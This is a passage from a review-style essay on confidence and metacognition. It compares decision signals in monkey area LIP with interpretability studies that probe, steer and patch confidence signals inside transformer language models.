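Nicholas Shea looks for that reason in what a signal does. In *Reward Prediction Error Signals Are Meta-Representational* (2014), Shea considers a simple learning system that keeps an estimate, E, of the reward an action will bring. When a reward r arrives, the system calculates an error and uses it to correct the estimate:

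δ = r − E

new E = E + αδ

Here α is the learning rate. If E is 0.6, r is 1 and α is 0.1, then δ is 0.4 and the estimate rises to 0.64. If E had been 1, the same reward would have produced no error. The error signal therefore depends on both the estimate and the reward, and the system uses it to change the estimate. This works only because δ matches the gap between reward and estimate. Shea concludes that the signal means roughly "the estimate was too low by this much, so raise it". *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* also says that, on Shea's account, the signal indicates how inaccurate the estimate is.

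This would be metarepresentation without concepts or feelings, and even simple animals could have it. Langland-Hassan worries that this standard is too easy to meet. Basic systems for perception and movement also make predictions and compare them with results, so swatting a fly or jumping rope would count as metacognitive. One can avoid this conclusion by accepting that metarepresentation is common but denying that it amounts to self-awareness, a claim Shea's argument doesn't need.

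Confidence in the dots task resembles the estimate, E, more than the error, δ. Suppose a monkey is 90 per cent confident and gets no drink. The error is −0.9, and it is about the monkey's estimate. The estimate is only about whether a drink will come. So Shea's argument supports second-order content for a signal that corrects confidence, but not for confidence itself.

The accuracy signal in LIP can't be an error signal of this kind, because it is present before the eye movement and therefore before any reward. It could still correct the decision in another way, if a low value made the monkey keep watching or reverse a choice it was about to make.

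### Introspection with its own noise

The philosopher Jorge Morales models introspection as signal detection. In perception, a judgement is more reliable when the stimulus is stronger relative to the noise. Morales proposes that an introspective judgement is likewise more reliable when the experience is more intense. Introspection would then have its own noise and criterion, so its accuracy would vary between situations.

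Suppose such a detector receives the strength of an internal state plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and outputs "strong" if the total is above 1. It labels a state of strength 2 as strong 84 per cent of the time, and a state of strength 0.5 as strong 31 per cent of the time. When it misses the state of strength 2, as it does 16 per cent of the time, it makes an error about the state, because the state was strong.

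Morales's subject is conscious experience, so only the structure of the model applies to LIP. A detector of this kind should respond to the strength of an internal state even when the stimulus stays the same, and it should sometimes be wrong about that state. Opting out meets the first condition, because it varied between replays of identical dots. But V is also a measure of motion, so anything that detects a strong V indirectly detects strong motion. The model describes how reliable introspection would be if the brain had it, but it doesn't distinguish an introspective signal from a noisy signal about the dots.

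### When the choice goes against the evidence

Together, the four positions suggest three things to look for:

| What to look for | Whose position makes it important |
|---|---|
| The signal follows the decision when the decision and the evidence about the dots disagree | Carruthers, who requires content about cognition |
| Other circuits use the signal to evaluate or correct the decision | Shea and, in a weaker form, Proust |
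| The signal can be wrong about the decision while the evidence is right | Morales |

As before, L is the log odds of rightward motion, and s is +1 if the monkey chose right and −1 if it chose left. A signal about direction follows L, a signal about how clear the motion is follows |L|, and a signal about whether the choice was right follows s × L. On ordinary trials the monkey chooses the direction the evidence favours, so s has the same sign as L, and s × L equals |L|. The last two signals differ only when the monkey chooses against its own evidence, so those are the trials that matter for the first test.

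| Evidence and choice | Direction (L) | Clarity (\|L\|) | Correctness (s × L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% right, chooses right | +2.2 | 2.2 | +2.2 |
| 90% right, chooses left | +2.2 | 2.2 | −2.2 |
| 90% left, chooses left | −2.2 | 2.2 | +2.2 |
| 90% left, chooses right | −2.2 | 2.2 | −2.2 |

Most errors in the dots task don't help with this test, because they happen when noise makes the evidence favour the wrong direction and the monkey chooses accordingly. A signal that followed |L| would also be lower on errors, so Zylberberg and Shadlen's success in predicting errors from LIP doesn't show that the signal follows s × L.

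In Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch's task, the monkeys occasionally made a second eye movement that reversed their first choice, presumably after their evidence had come to oppose it. Researchers could check whether the LIP signal that predicts a high bet collapses just before the second movement. The comparison would be difficult because such trials were rare and the movement itself changes LIP activity.

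The monkeys in the stimulation experiments also developed a bias, but it probably doesn't produce trials of this kind. If the bias simply adds to V, the choice still follows V, so these trials are ordinary ones in the table.

LIP activity could pass this test without representing a state of the decision process. Fleming and Daw describe second-order inference as "inferring the state of the decider" and contrast it with passive sensitivity to difficulty. In their post-decisional model, an observer can notice that a choice conflicts with later evidence without inferring the decider's state.

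The signal could also reflect expected reward, since a monkey whose eyes slip to the wrong target should stop expecting a drink. To test this, the experimenters could show a cue just after the choice on some trials, indicating that a drink will come whether or not the choice was correct. After a slip, the cue would raise a signal about reward but leave a signal about correctness low.

Carruthers could still object that such a signal is about an eye movement, not a judgement. Comparing slips with misjudgements would address this. The monkey answers wrongly in both cases, but in a slip it has judged the dots correctly, so a signal that represents the judgement should differ between the two. No one has made this comparison in LIP, and it may be the closest an experiment on monkeys can come to testing the distinction Carruthers cares about.

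### What the rest of the brain does with the signal

The recordings show that LIP activity predicts the bet, but they don't show which circuits use that activity. If the monkey only associates certain patterns of activity with a worthwhile sure bet, as Kiani and Shadlen suggest it could, the signal helps it choose between rewards, and there is little reason to say that the signal represents the monkey's own decision.

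Other uses of confidence would suggest that it does represent one's own decision. Pouget and colleagues show that an ideal learner needs confidence to use feedback properly. If a learner gives two wrong answers, one with confidence 0.95 and the other with 0.55, the first error is more surprising and gives the learner more reason to change how it turns images into answers. A confidence signal that controlled this kind of learning would help correct the process that produced the decision, which is close to the role Shea describes.

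A signal might also end the decision. The link that So and colleagues found between LIP's direction and stopping signals suggests that the state of the evidence helps determine when the monkey stops deliberating. For Proust that could be a simple case of metacognitive control, but for Carruthers it would be an executive process with no content about the decision. They can agree on every fact about the circuit and still disagree about whether this process is metacognitive, so more recordings of the same kind won't settle the question.

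The link to eye movements also makes it less likely that LIP contains a general monitor of decisions. Fetsch and colleagues point out that for decisions about things other than eye movements, the brain would have to read confidence from other areas. They see their results as evidence of an early stage at which certainty emerges directly from the decision process, and think later stages may make it independent of the task. Rats' orbitofrontal neurons, which encode confidence for both smells and sounds, could belong to such a later stage.

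### Errors about the decision alone

A representation can be wrong, so a signal that represents the decision should be able to misrepresent it even when the evidence about the dots is right. A population that carries only V can't misrepresent V in this way, because it has no second signal that could disagree with V. If confidence is only another way of reading V, any such error has to arise in the circuit that reads V.

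The stimulation experiments aren't a suitable case because the current altered the evidence itself. Even when the current added noise and the monkeys' confidence was misplaced, that confidence originated in the evidence.

The silencing experiments come closer. Rats with a silenced orbitofrontal cortex chose as accurately as before but waited too long after errors and too briefly after correct choices, so the silencing disrupted something downstream of the choice.

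The faulty signal wasn't necessarily wrong about the choice. If a smudged photocopy of a weather map shows rain over a dry city, the copy is wrong about the weather. It would be wrong about the original map only if someone were using it to find out what the original shows. Similarly, a degraded copy of V might misrepresent the dots or the coming reward, depending on how the brain uses it, so this test can't be run without the previous one.

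In LIP, researchers would have to change the activity that predicts accuracy without changing V, which nobody has done. If this raised the monkey's bets, they could check whether it changed other behavior too. A monkey that also learned less from its correct answers, or ended a second look at the dots sooner, would be acting as though its decision had been better than it was. A change in the bets alone would be easier to explain as a mistake about the drink.

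### Two descriptions from one laboratory

Kiani and Shadlen saw no need for metacognitive explanations in 2009. In their 2014 review with Fetsch, they call the degree of confidence in a decision "a rudimentary but important form of self-knowledge" and add that judging confidence often amounts to judging how reliable the evidence behind the decision was. Their mechanism is essentially the same as in 2009.

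The two statements are compatible if "metacognition" changed its meaning. In 2009 it meant an additional process that monitors the decision, and the model worked without one. In 2014 it meant the ability to act on information about one's own decision process, and the same model explains how a monkey could have that ability. Proust could accept the second use, since it requires no metarepresentation. Carruthers would reply that the ability is executive and that the review has not shown it to be more than that.

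Fetsch and colleagues defend the label by comparing confidence with vision. They argue that explaining how neurons produce confidence doesn't show that monkeys lack metacognition, just as explaining how neurons produce sight doesn't show that nobody sees. They are right about that, but nobody doubted that vision represents the visible world before neuroscientists explained it, whereas the dispute here is about what the monkey's confidence represents.

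The review's wording contains the ambiguity. The question "How reliable was the evidence on which my decision was based?" mentions a decision, unlike "How clearly were the dots moving?" In the LIP experiments so far, a monkey that could answer only the second question could have placed much the same bets.

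## Reading confidence out of a transformer's residual stream

Neuroscientists have to estimate a monkey's decision variable from a sample of its neurons. In a language model, researchers can read every activation and know exactly how the model turns those activations into an answer, so they can compare a possible confidence signal directly with the quantity that determined the choice.

### From the final vector to an answer

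To choose its next token, a transformer takes the residual stream at the latest token, after the last layer, and rescales it. Call the result h. Every token i in the model's vocabulary has its own list of weights, w_i, and the model gives that token the score w_i · h, known as its logit. The logit margin is the difference between the scores of the best answer, a, and the second-best, b:

logit margin = w_a · h − w_b · h = (w_a − w_b) · h

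The model converts scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The total cancels when one probability is divided by another, so

log[P(a)/P(b)] = (w_a − w_b) · h

With only two possible answers, a margin of 2 gives the better one a probability of 0.88.

The margin plays the same role as V in the dots task. If a and b are fixed options, such as "left" and "right", its sign determines the answer and its size measures how strongly the scores favour that answer. Researchers can also track the margin through the layers by applying the final rescaling and weights to earlier ones. *Reason to Rote* (2025) uses this technique, called the logit lens.

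However, P(a) is the probability that the model will give answer a, not the probability that a is right. The two match only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with a probability of 0.88 are right 88 per cent of the time.

The margin also leaves out every option below the second. Answer probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 give the same margin as 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05, because the best answer is twice as likely as the second-best in both cases. Entropy, −Σ P log P, measures how widely the probabilities are spread. It is 1.33 for the first set and 0.97 for the second, so researchers often use it alongside the margin.

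### Does the margin behave like a decision variable?

In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked models that can read images to make simple visual judgements, such as which of two patches had the higher contrast. A transformer computes the same scores whenever it gets the same input, whereas a monkey's neurons are noisy, so the researchers made many pictures with equally strong evidence but different irrelevant details, such as the exact positions of the shapes.

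In Qwen 2.5 7B, the margin rose steadily with the evidence for one answer over the other. Its size also predicted accuracy among pictures with equally strong evidence. In the contrast task, evidence strength alone predicted correct answers with an AUC of 0.864, margin size with 0.907, and the two together with 0.926. As the evidence got stronger, the margin grew on correct answers and shrank on errors, as it would in a one-sample observer.

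Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 12B and Gemini Flash 3 behaved similarly, except that Gemma 3's margin on errors in the contrast task stayed flat. The pattern also appeared when Qwen judged which of two cities had more people, although it was right on only 61.8 per cent of those questions. With blurred pictures of more complicated scenes, the margin still predicted accuracy but no longer shrank on errors. (Newer models have superseded Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and Gemini Flash 3.)

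These results support treating the margin as a decision variable, at least in simple tasks. They don't count against a separate confidence signal, because Fleming and Daw's simulations produced the same pattern whether they used one internal sample or two. Kumaran and colleagues say models may also construct a second-stage evaluation of their answers.

They also let a model withdraw its answer in the contrast task, and told it to keep an answer only if it had at least a 60 per cent chance of being right. It withdrew 87.7 per cent of its answers. Of those it kept, 99.95 per cent were correct, compared with 92.2 per cent overall. The margin predicted these withdrawals better than the strength of the evidence did. But 91.2 per cent of the withdrawn answers were also correct, so the model used a far stricter cut-off than it was told to. As with the monkeys' sure bets, how often it withdrew is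 a poor guide to how likely it was to be right.

### Training a probe to predict correctness

A linear probe for correctness reads the residual stream along one fixed direction, p:

P(correct) = σ(p · h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The term b is a constant, and h can come from any layer and any token. Researchers record h on many questions, grade the model's answers, and choose the p and b that best predict which answers are right. A simpler method sets p to the average h on correct answers minus the average h on wrong ones. The margin, by contrast, uses the direction w_a − w_b, which changes whenever the two leading answers change.

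This line of research took shape with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). Kadavath and colleagues showed models their own proposed answers and measured the probability the models gave to "True". They also trained models to predict, from a question, whether they could answer it. Larger models were well calibrated on many multiple-choice questions, but less so when an option was replaced with "none of the above". The trained predictions carried over to some new kinds of question and reflected hints and source material in the prompt. The models were proprietary and have long since been superseded.

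Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested a similar idea on six open models. They recorded the residual stream at the end of each question, before the model had generated anything, and found the direction that separated questions it went on to answer correctly from those it got wrong. They used general trivia questions from TriviaQA to find this direction, then tested it on other subjects.

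They compared it with a classifier that saw only a numerical summary of the question's text, and with the confidence the model stated when asked. The AUCs for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, were:

| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.580 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.708 | 0.583 | 0.594 |
| Countries of cities | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.694 |
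| Olympic medals | 0.770 | 0.568 | 0.665 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.449 | 0.913 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 0.499 | 0.573 | 0.598 |

In the other five models, the text classifier did better than the probe on TriviaQA itself but worse on nearly all the new factual questions. The probe had therefore learned something more general than which trivia topics were hard. It failed on word problems in every model, so it doesn't measure correctness in general. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did not compare the probe with the margin or entropy, so we don't know whether it adds anything to the model's own output scores.

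### The same margin with different probe values

Suppose h has two entries and there are two possible answers, with weights w_a = (2, 1) and w_b = (1, 1). The margin's direction is then (1, 0). Suppose also that a trained probe has p = (0.5, 1) and b = 0.

| | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| h | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Score of a | 5 | 3 |
| Score of b | 3 | 1 |
| Margin | 2 | 2 |
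| Probability of giving answer a | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Probe value | σ(1 + 1) = 0.88 | σ(1 − 1) = 0.50 |

The margin and the entropy are the same for both questions, so neither can explain why the probe's values differ. If the model is right more often on new questions like the first than on new questions like the second, the probe is picking up information that the margin and entropy don't contain. If the model is right equally often on both kinds, the probe has only learned a peculiarity of its training questions.

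To test this on real data, researchers can fit

log odds of being correct = c₀ + c₁ × margin + c₂ × entropy + c₃ × (p · h)

and check whether the last term improves predictions. The signal is distinct in information if it does so on questions and whole datasets that the probe was not trained on. New datasets matter because every dataset has its own giveaways, such as a topic on which the model nearly always fails.

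A probe of the final vector, h, must be compared with a summary of the output, such as the margin and entropy, because h can normally be recovered from the full list of scores. In Qwen 2.5 7B, h has 3,584 entries and the vocabulary contains many times more tokens. The probe can therefore reveal information missing from the margin, but only earlier layers or earlier tokens could contain information missing from the output as a whole.

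### Do probes beat output probabilities?

Entropy and correctness should sometimes diverge, because a model can confidently repeat a common misconception, giving a wrong answer with low entropy. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained to predict a form of entropy failed to separate right from wrong answers, while probes trained on correctness succeeded.

Early comparisons favoured probes. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found that a linear classifier reading the exact answer tokens detected errors better than existing methods, though it generalised only between tasks requiring similar skills. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports that a linear probe scored candidate answers about 40 per cent better, on average, than methods based on token probabilities. Its models included Mistral-7B-Instruct, which is now out of date.

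A large lead can come from a weak comparison, though. *Correctness Is a Direction*, an early draft by Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), reported that choosing answers along a correctness direction raised Qwen 2.5 1.5B's score on a science test from 41.0 to 61.1 per cent. The lower figure came from choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, which also depends on the answer's length and phrasing. The paper's later title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, suggests that the researchers no longer draw the same conclusion.

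In some programming tasks, probes predict correctness little or no better than entropy or log-probability. According to *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a probe predicted the correctness of code from DiffuCoder-7B with an AUC of 0.842, against 0.838 for entropy. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe scored 0.677, below the 0.703 for the code's log-probability.

Comparing a probe with one output measure at a time still doesn't show how much information the two share. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a combined baseline from everything they could get without the residual stream, including the margins and entropy over the candidate answers, agreement between repeated answers, and the words of the question and the response. They then added a probe's output and measured the improvement.

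The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both since superseded, on two cybersecurity tasks. One was a multiple-choice test. In the other, the model had to recall the catalogue number of a weakness or attack technique, and they counted an error if it gave a number that didn't exist.

| Model and task | Baseline | Probe alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 |
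| Llama, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 |
| Qwen, catalogue numbers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Llama, catalogue numbers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |

Used alone, the probe scored highest on the task where it added least to the baseline, because the baseline was already nearly perfect there. On the multiple-choice questions, it added about 0.03 for Qwen and 0.04 for Llama. These gains are statistically reliable and are the clearest evidence here that the residual stream contains information about correctness beyond what the margin and entropy provide.

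A more flexible probe might detect more than a linear one. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports that non-linear probes outperformed linear ones in Gemma-2-2b-it and Llama-3.2-3b. Li and colleagues tried several alternatives on Qwen's multiple-choice answers, but none added more than their original linear probe.

Two weaknesses remain. The baseline represented text by counting words and short strings of letters, so the probe may have helped only because the residual stream better summarizes what a question is about. The researchers also trained and tested their probes on the same collections of questions. Li and colleagues controlled for the margin and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested new datasets, but neither study did both.

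### Difficulty and self-knowledge

A probe could predict a model's errors from the difficulty of the questions alone, just as a teacher can often predict that pupils will fail the hardest questions without knowing anything about a particular pupil. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a linear probe can read a problem's difficulty from the residual stream, and that the probe tracks difficulty much better than entropy does. A probe could therefore pass the test for information beyond entropy just by measuring difficulty.

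Comparing a probe with other models' results on the same items can help show whether it detects self-knowledge or just how hard the items are. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), which covers six models, probes predicted a model's failures with AUCs between 0.58 and 0.72. The average failure rate of the other five models on the same item predicted them better, with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.93. The paper concludes that the probes mostly detect difficulty shared across models, and that they are useful for predicting errors but are not evidence of self-knowledge.

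Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that such comparisons can hide self-knowledge. Two models are both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions, so a probe of Gemma can predict Llama's mistakes by predicting Gemma's own. They therefore looked at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, where a signal of general difficulty can't predict both results.

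They compared Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, all of which have newer successors. Probing the model that would answer was consistently better than probing another model on the disputed questions, but on the full set of factual questions it was no better in two cases out of three. The advantage was small. When they added the larger Qwen 3 32B as a competitor, it was 0.015 to 0.034 AUC for the three original models on TriviaQA. There was no advantage in mathematics.

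This is a good reply to the claim that probes detect only general difficulty, but the remaining signal could still be the model's familiarity with the subject. If Llama's training text contained many pages about a minor composer and Gemma's contained few, Llama's residual stream might reflect that familiarity without representing anything about Llama's answer. Perner's objection to the monkey experiments applies here too, because a question's difficulty for a particular model depends on that model's abilities.

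Comparing two answers by one model to the same question controls for difficulty and topic. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, did this with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. A probe on the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning about logic puzzles predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probability of those tokens. The test included only responses that had not yet stated an answer by that point.

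On 1,164 further puzzles, token probabilities and simple facts about the question predicted correctness about as well as the probe did, which suggests that much of the probe's original advantage came from tracking puzzle difficulty. But when Kirin paired a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle, the probe ranked the right one higher 74 per cent of the time.

The visible reasoning might explain that result, though difficulty can't. Another language model, fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens, did about as well as the probe. An early mistake in the reasoning would be enough to tell the answers apart, and an outside reader could notice it too. The comparison also used only 73 pairs, and the results on mathematical word problems were too uncertain to show whether the effect extends beyond logic puzzles.

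### Right answers and endorsed answers

A probe trained on correctness may instead detect whether the model would endorse its answer, because the two usually coincide. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two. Four models (Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B) each gave several answers to questions about mathematics and films. Lu asked each model, in a separate prompt, whether each of its answers was correct.

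The informative cases were right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. Lu read the residual stream at the end of each answer, before asking the model to judge that answer. A signal of correctness should be higher for the rejected right answers, whereas a signal of the model's judgement should be higher for the endorsed wrong ones.

When Lu fitted a direction only to correctness on one subject and tested it on the other, it favoured the endorsed wrong answers in all eight comparisons, with AUCs between 0.57 and 0.87. Lu then used all four combinations of correctness and judgement to estimate separate directions for correctness and judgement. The judgement direction predicted judgements in the other subject with AUCs between 0.57 and 0.93. The correctness direction predicted correctness worse than chance, with AUCs between 0.17 and 0.44. The gap between the two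 remained after Lu controlled for the answers' length and average log-probability.

This counts against the idea that these directions reveal a hidden record of the truth, but less so against the idea that they reveal confidence. Confidence is an estimate of being right, so it should be high when the model wrongly represents its answer as correct, just as a confident monkey will bet on a wrong answer.

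The result also gives some reason to think the signal concerns the answer, since the signal predicts how the model will later evaluate that answer. But familiar wording could raise both the signal and the later endorsement, even if the model evaluated nothing before the second prompt. Lu notes that the signal could reflect commitment to an answer as well as monitoring of its correctness. The result also comes from selected cases in which the model gave both right and wrong answers to a question and judged both confidently.

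### Information the model may not use

*What do your logits know?* (2026) emphasises that a probe shows what information a researcher can extract, which may not be what the model uses. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), for example, a probe of the final layer recovered the correct candidate with 74 per cent accuracy, 37 times better than chance, on trials where the model had output the wrong one.

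Similarly, *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the true answer and another to predict the model's choice. The first probe was right more often than the model itself, so the residual stream held information about the correct answer that the model's choice did not always reflect. The second probe often predicted the choice with over 90 per cent accuracy.

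The best reply to this objection is behavioural evidence. In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' study, some models answered "I don't know" without being offered that option, and those questions lay at the lowest end of the correctness direction. This suggests the direction is related to something that affects the answer, but a shared cause could produce the same correlation. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tests whether confidence causes a model to withhold its answers, which requires experiments that change the signal.

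### Confidence before there is an answer

A probe that reads only the question can't measure confidence in a particular answer, because it gives the same value to every answer the model might produce. If the model answers "Paris" on one run and "Lyon" on the next, the probe can't rank them, so its AUC for answers to the same question is exactly 0.5.

However, the model may have selected an answer before writing it. It computes the first token of its answer from the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, so the choice of a one-word answer is already under way there. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also had their models always take the highest-scoring token, so each question led to only one answer. The probe's value could therefore concern the answer the model was about to give. It could equally reflect general competence on the topic, much as people can sense that they know the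 name of a capital city before they recall it.

Random sampling could help distinguish these possibilities. Suppose the scores give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1, and the model samples "Lyon". This resembles a monkey whose eyes slip to the wrong target. The model then processes "Lyon" as part of its input. A probe that reads the residual stream after this token should give a low value if it tracks whether the stated answer is right, and a high one if it tracks only how easy the question is.

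A low value still wouldn't show that the model represents the answer as its own. The residual stream depends only on the text so far, so it would be identical if a researcher, rather than the model, had written "Lyon".

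## Changing a transformer's internal signals to test what confidence depends on

To find out whether a model uses the information a probe reads from its residual stream, researchers have to change that information and rerun the model on the same text.

### Steering, ablation and patching

Activation steering adds a vector to the residual stream while the model is running. To find a vector for confidence, researchers usually compare activity on high-confidence and low-confidence trials:

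v = average h on high-confidence trials − average h on low-confidence trials

new h = h + αv

The number α sets the dose, and a negative α should lower confidence.

Ablation removes information, much as muscimol does in an animal. Researchers often replace the activity at one layer and token with its average over many trials. If this changes the model's behaviour, that behaviour depended on the information removed.

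Patching tests whether activity in one place is enough to produce a behaviour. Researchers save the activity from a normal run, run the model again with damaged input, and copy the saved activity into this second run at a single layer and token. If the damage lowers stated confidence from 0.9 to 0.1 and the patch raises it to 0.5, the patch has recovered half of the loss.

### Changing the evidence or only the confidence

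These methods allow two experiments. Researchers can change the evidence for an answer, as the current in the motion areas did, and expect both the answer and the confidence to change. Or they can change only a possible confidence signal. If the model uses that signal, its stated confidence or whether it answers should change while its preferred answer stays the same.

The two-entry example from the probe calculations shows the difference. The answer weights are (2, 1) and (1, 1), the probe direction is (0.5, 1), and h starts at (2, 1).

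| Change to h | Margin for answer a | Model's answer | Probe value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | a | 0.88 |
| Add (−3, 0), against the evidence for a | −1 | b | 0.62 |
| Add (0, −2), at right angles to the margin | 2 | a | 0.50 |

This works exactly only at the final vector. Later layers transform anything added earlier, so researchers have to check that the answer hasn't changed.

Even a clean result could have two explanations. The signal might control the output by making the model sound surer or spreading its probabilities, without estimating whether the answer is right. Or it might represent correctness. In that case, it should normally differ between right and wrong answers, and changing it should affect several behaviours that depend on being right.

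### Neurons that spread out the output

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest example of a control on the output. It studies "entropy neurons" in the last layer. These neurons have large output weights but barely affect any token's score directly, because they write to directions that the matrix computing those scores maps to nearly zero.

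They affect the output through layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its scores. Suppose the part of the vector that determines the scores has a length of 3, and an entropy neuron adds a component of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length is now 5, so rescaling shrinks the part that determines the scores to three-fifths of its former size. A margin of 2 between two answers' scores becomes 1.2, so the higher-scoring answer stays ahead, but its probability falls from 0.88 to 0.77.

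To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced neurons' activity with its average, once letting the rescaling respond and once holding it fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, whether the rescaling could respond made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, much of the effect depended on the rescaling. They found similar neurons in several other models of up to 7 billion parameters, all now long out of date.

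Dividing every score by the same amount changes confidence without changing the choice, as does dividing evidence by estimated noise in Boundy-Singer and colleagues' model. But a divisor estimates reliability only if it changes with reliability. In text that repeats itself, entropy neurons lower the model's confidence in its predictions, which limits the penalty for confident mistakes. This looks more like a general precaution than a judgement about one answer.

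Later work has confirmed the mechanism but found its role to be limited. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing the contribution of three such neurons from GPT-2 Medium lowered the output's entropy by just over 3 per cent and changed the prediction loss by only 0.1 per cent. According to *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), models have nearly the same entropy neurons before and after the training that turns them into assistants, so these neurons can't explain why that training changes the models' confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) investigates whether entropy neurons also help regulate copying from the prompt.

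### Stated confidence and the token after the answer

A model's stated confidence seems to depend on a different signal. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own earlier answer. The model then rated that answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

The researchers focused on the line break right after the answer. The model's activity there can't depend on the request for a rating, because the request comes later in the prompt. Yet steering at the line break raised or lowered the rating, with the largest effects in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. Steering at the next token had no effect. At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its rating, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. The confidence information therefore seems to exist before the model produces the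 rating and to reach the rating later.

Patching supported this. When the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages, confidence fell to the lowest level. Restoring the line break's activity at layer 25 recovered 24.3 per cent of the loss, while restoring the next token's activity recovered none. The signal at the line break is therefore only part of what determines the rating.

The researchers also swapped activity at the line break between trials. In high-confidence trials, inserting activity from a low-confidence trial lowered the confidence rating more than inserting activity from another high-confidence trial. The opposite swap raised ratings. This is good evidence that activity at the line break carries information about confidence and not just the content of the answer.

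In these experiments, the answer stayed the same by design because it was already written in the prompt. The better evidence for a separate signal is that six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10 per cent of the variance in ratings, and activity at the line break explained a further 38 per cent.

Kumaran and colleagues also found that steering at the position just before the answer did not affect the rating. They take this as evidence against a first-order account, because the model uses that position to generate the answer. But the model could still read the question and answer, and could assess both again at the line break. The result therefore shows that the rating doesn't depend on activity stored at that position, but not that the rating and the answer depend on different knowledge.

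Other interventions suggest that part of this machinery controls what the model says about its confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence changed roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering, even when the model only gave a rating and did not solve the problem. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated ratings in two models with about 3 billion parameters to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and late layers. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports that the model expresses certainty by default and that a small group of features pushes it to express uncertainty. If so, a high rating may mean only that nothing triggered those features.

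### Detecting errors after answering

A signal that represents correctness should do more than change a confidence rating. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B to judge whether its trivia answers were right. The model accepted 98 per cent of its correct answers and 68 per cent of its wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, its stated confidence predicted which ones it would accept (AUC 0.737), while token probabilities were no better than chance (AUC 0.481).

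The measure of error detection was d′, which is zero when a judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Patching the line break's activity at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74 per cent of the loss. Ablating the line break alone had no effect, but ablating it together with the answer's last token lowered d′ more than ablating that token alone (to 0.31 rather than 0.82 at layer 27). The two positions seem to hold overlapping information.

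This is the strongest evidence here for a representation of correctness, since similar activity after the answer supports both ratings and error detection. Kumaran and colleagues go further and call it a second-order architecture in Fleming and Daw's sense. They argue that if a model always gives its most probable answer, it can't use that probability to detect its errors.

Like people's ability to notice their own errors, this rules out the simplest first-order model but not a post-decisional one. By the line break, the transformer has processed the question further and can compare it with the whole answer.

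The model also detected errors in wrong answers that the researchers supplied, with d′ ranging from 2.57 to 5.08 depending on how plausible the answers were. So the model can detect whether an answer fits a question without having produced it. The signal tracks an answer's correctness, but these results don't show that it is about the model's own decision.

### Does confidence make a model abstain?

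The closest equivalent to the monkeys' sure bet is an option to abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Gemma 3 27B answered factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. Without steering, it abstained on 28.2 per cent of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5 per cent, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0 per cent.

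The effect is large, but the researchers derived the steering vector partly from the probability of abstaining. They selected 25 trials on which the best answer was much more probable than abstaining, and 25 on which the two were close. All 50 answers were correct. The difference between the two groups could therefore reflect a push towards or away from abstaining (option 5) as well as confidence in the other four options.

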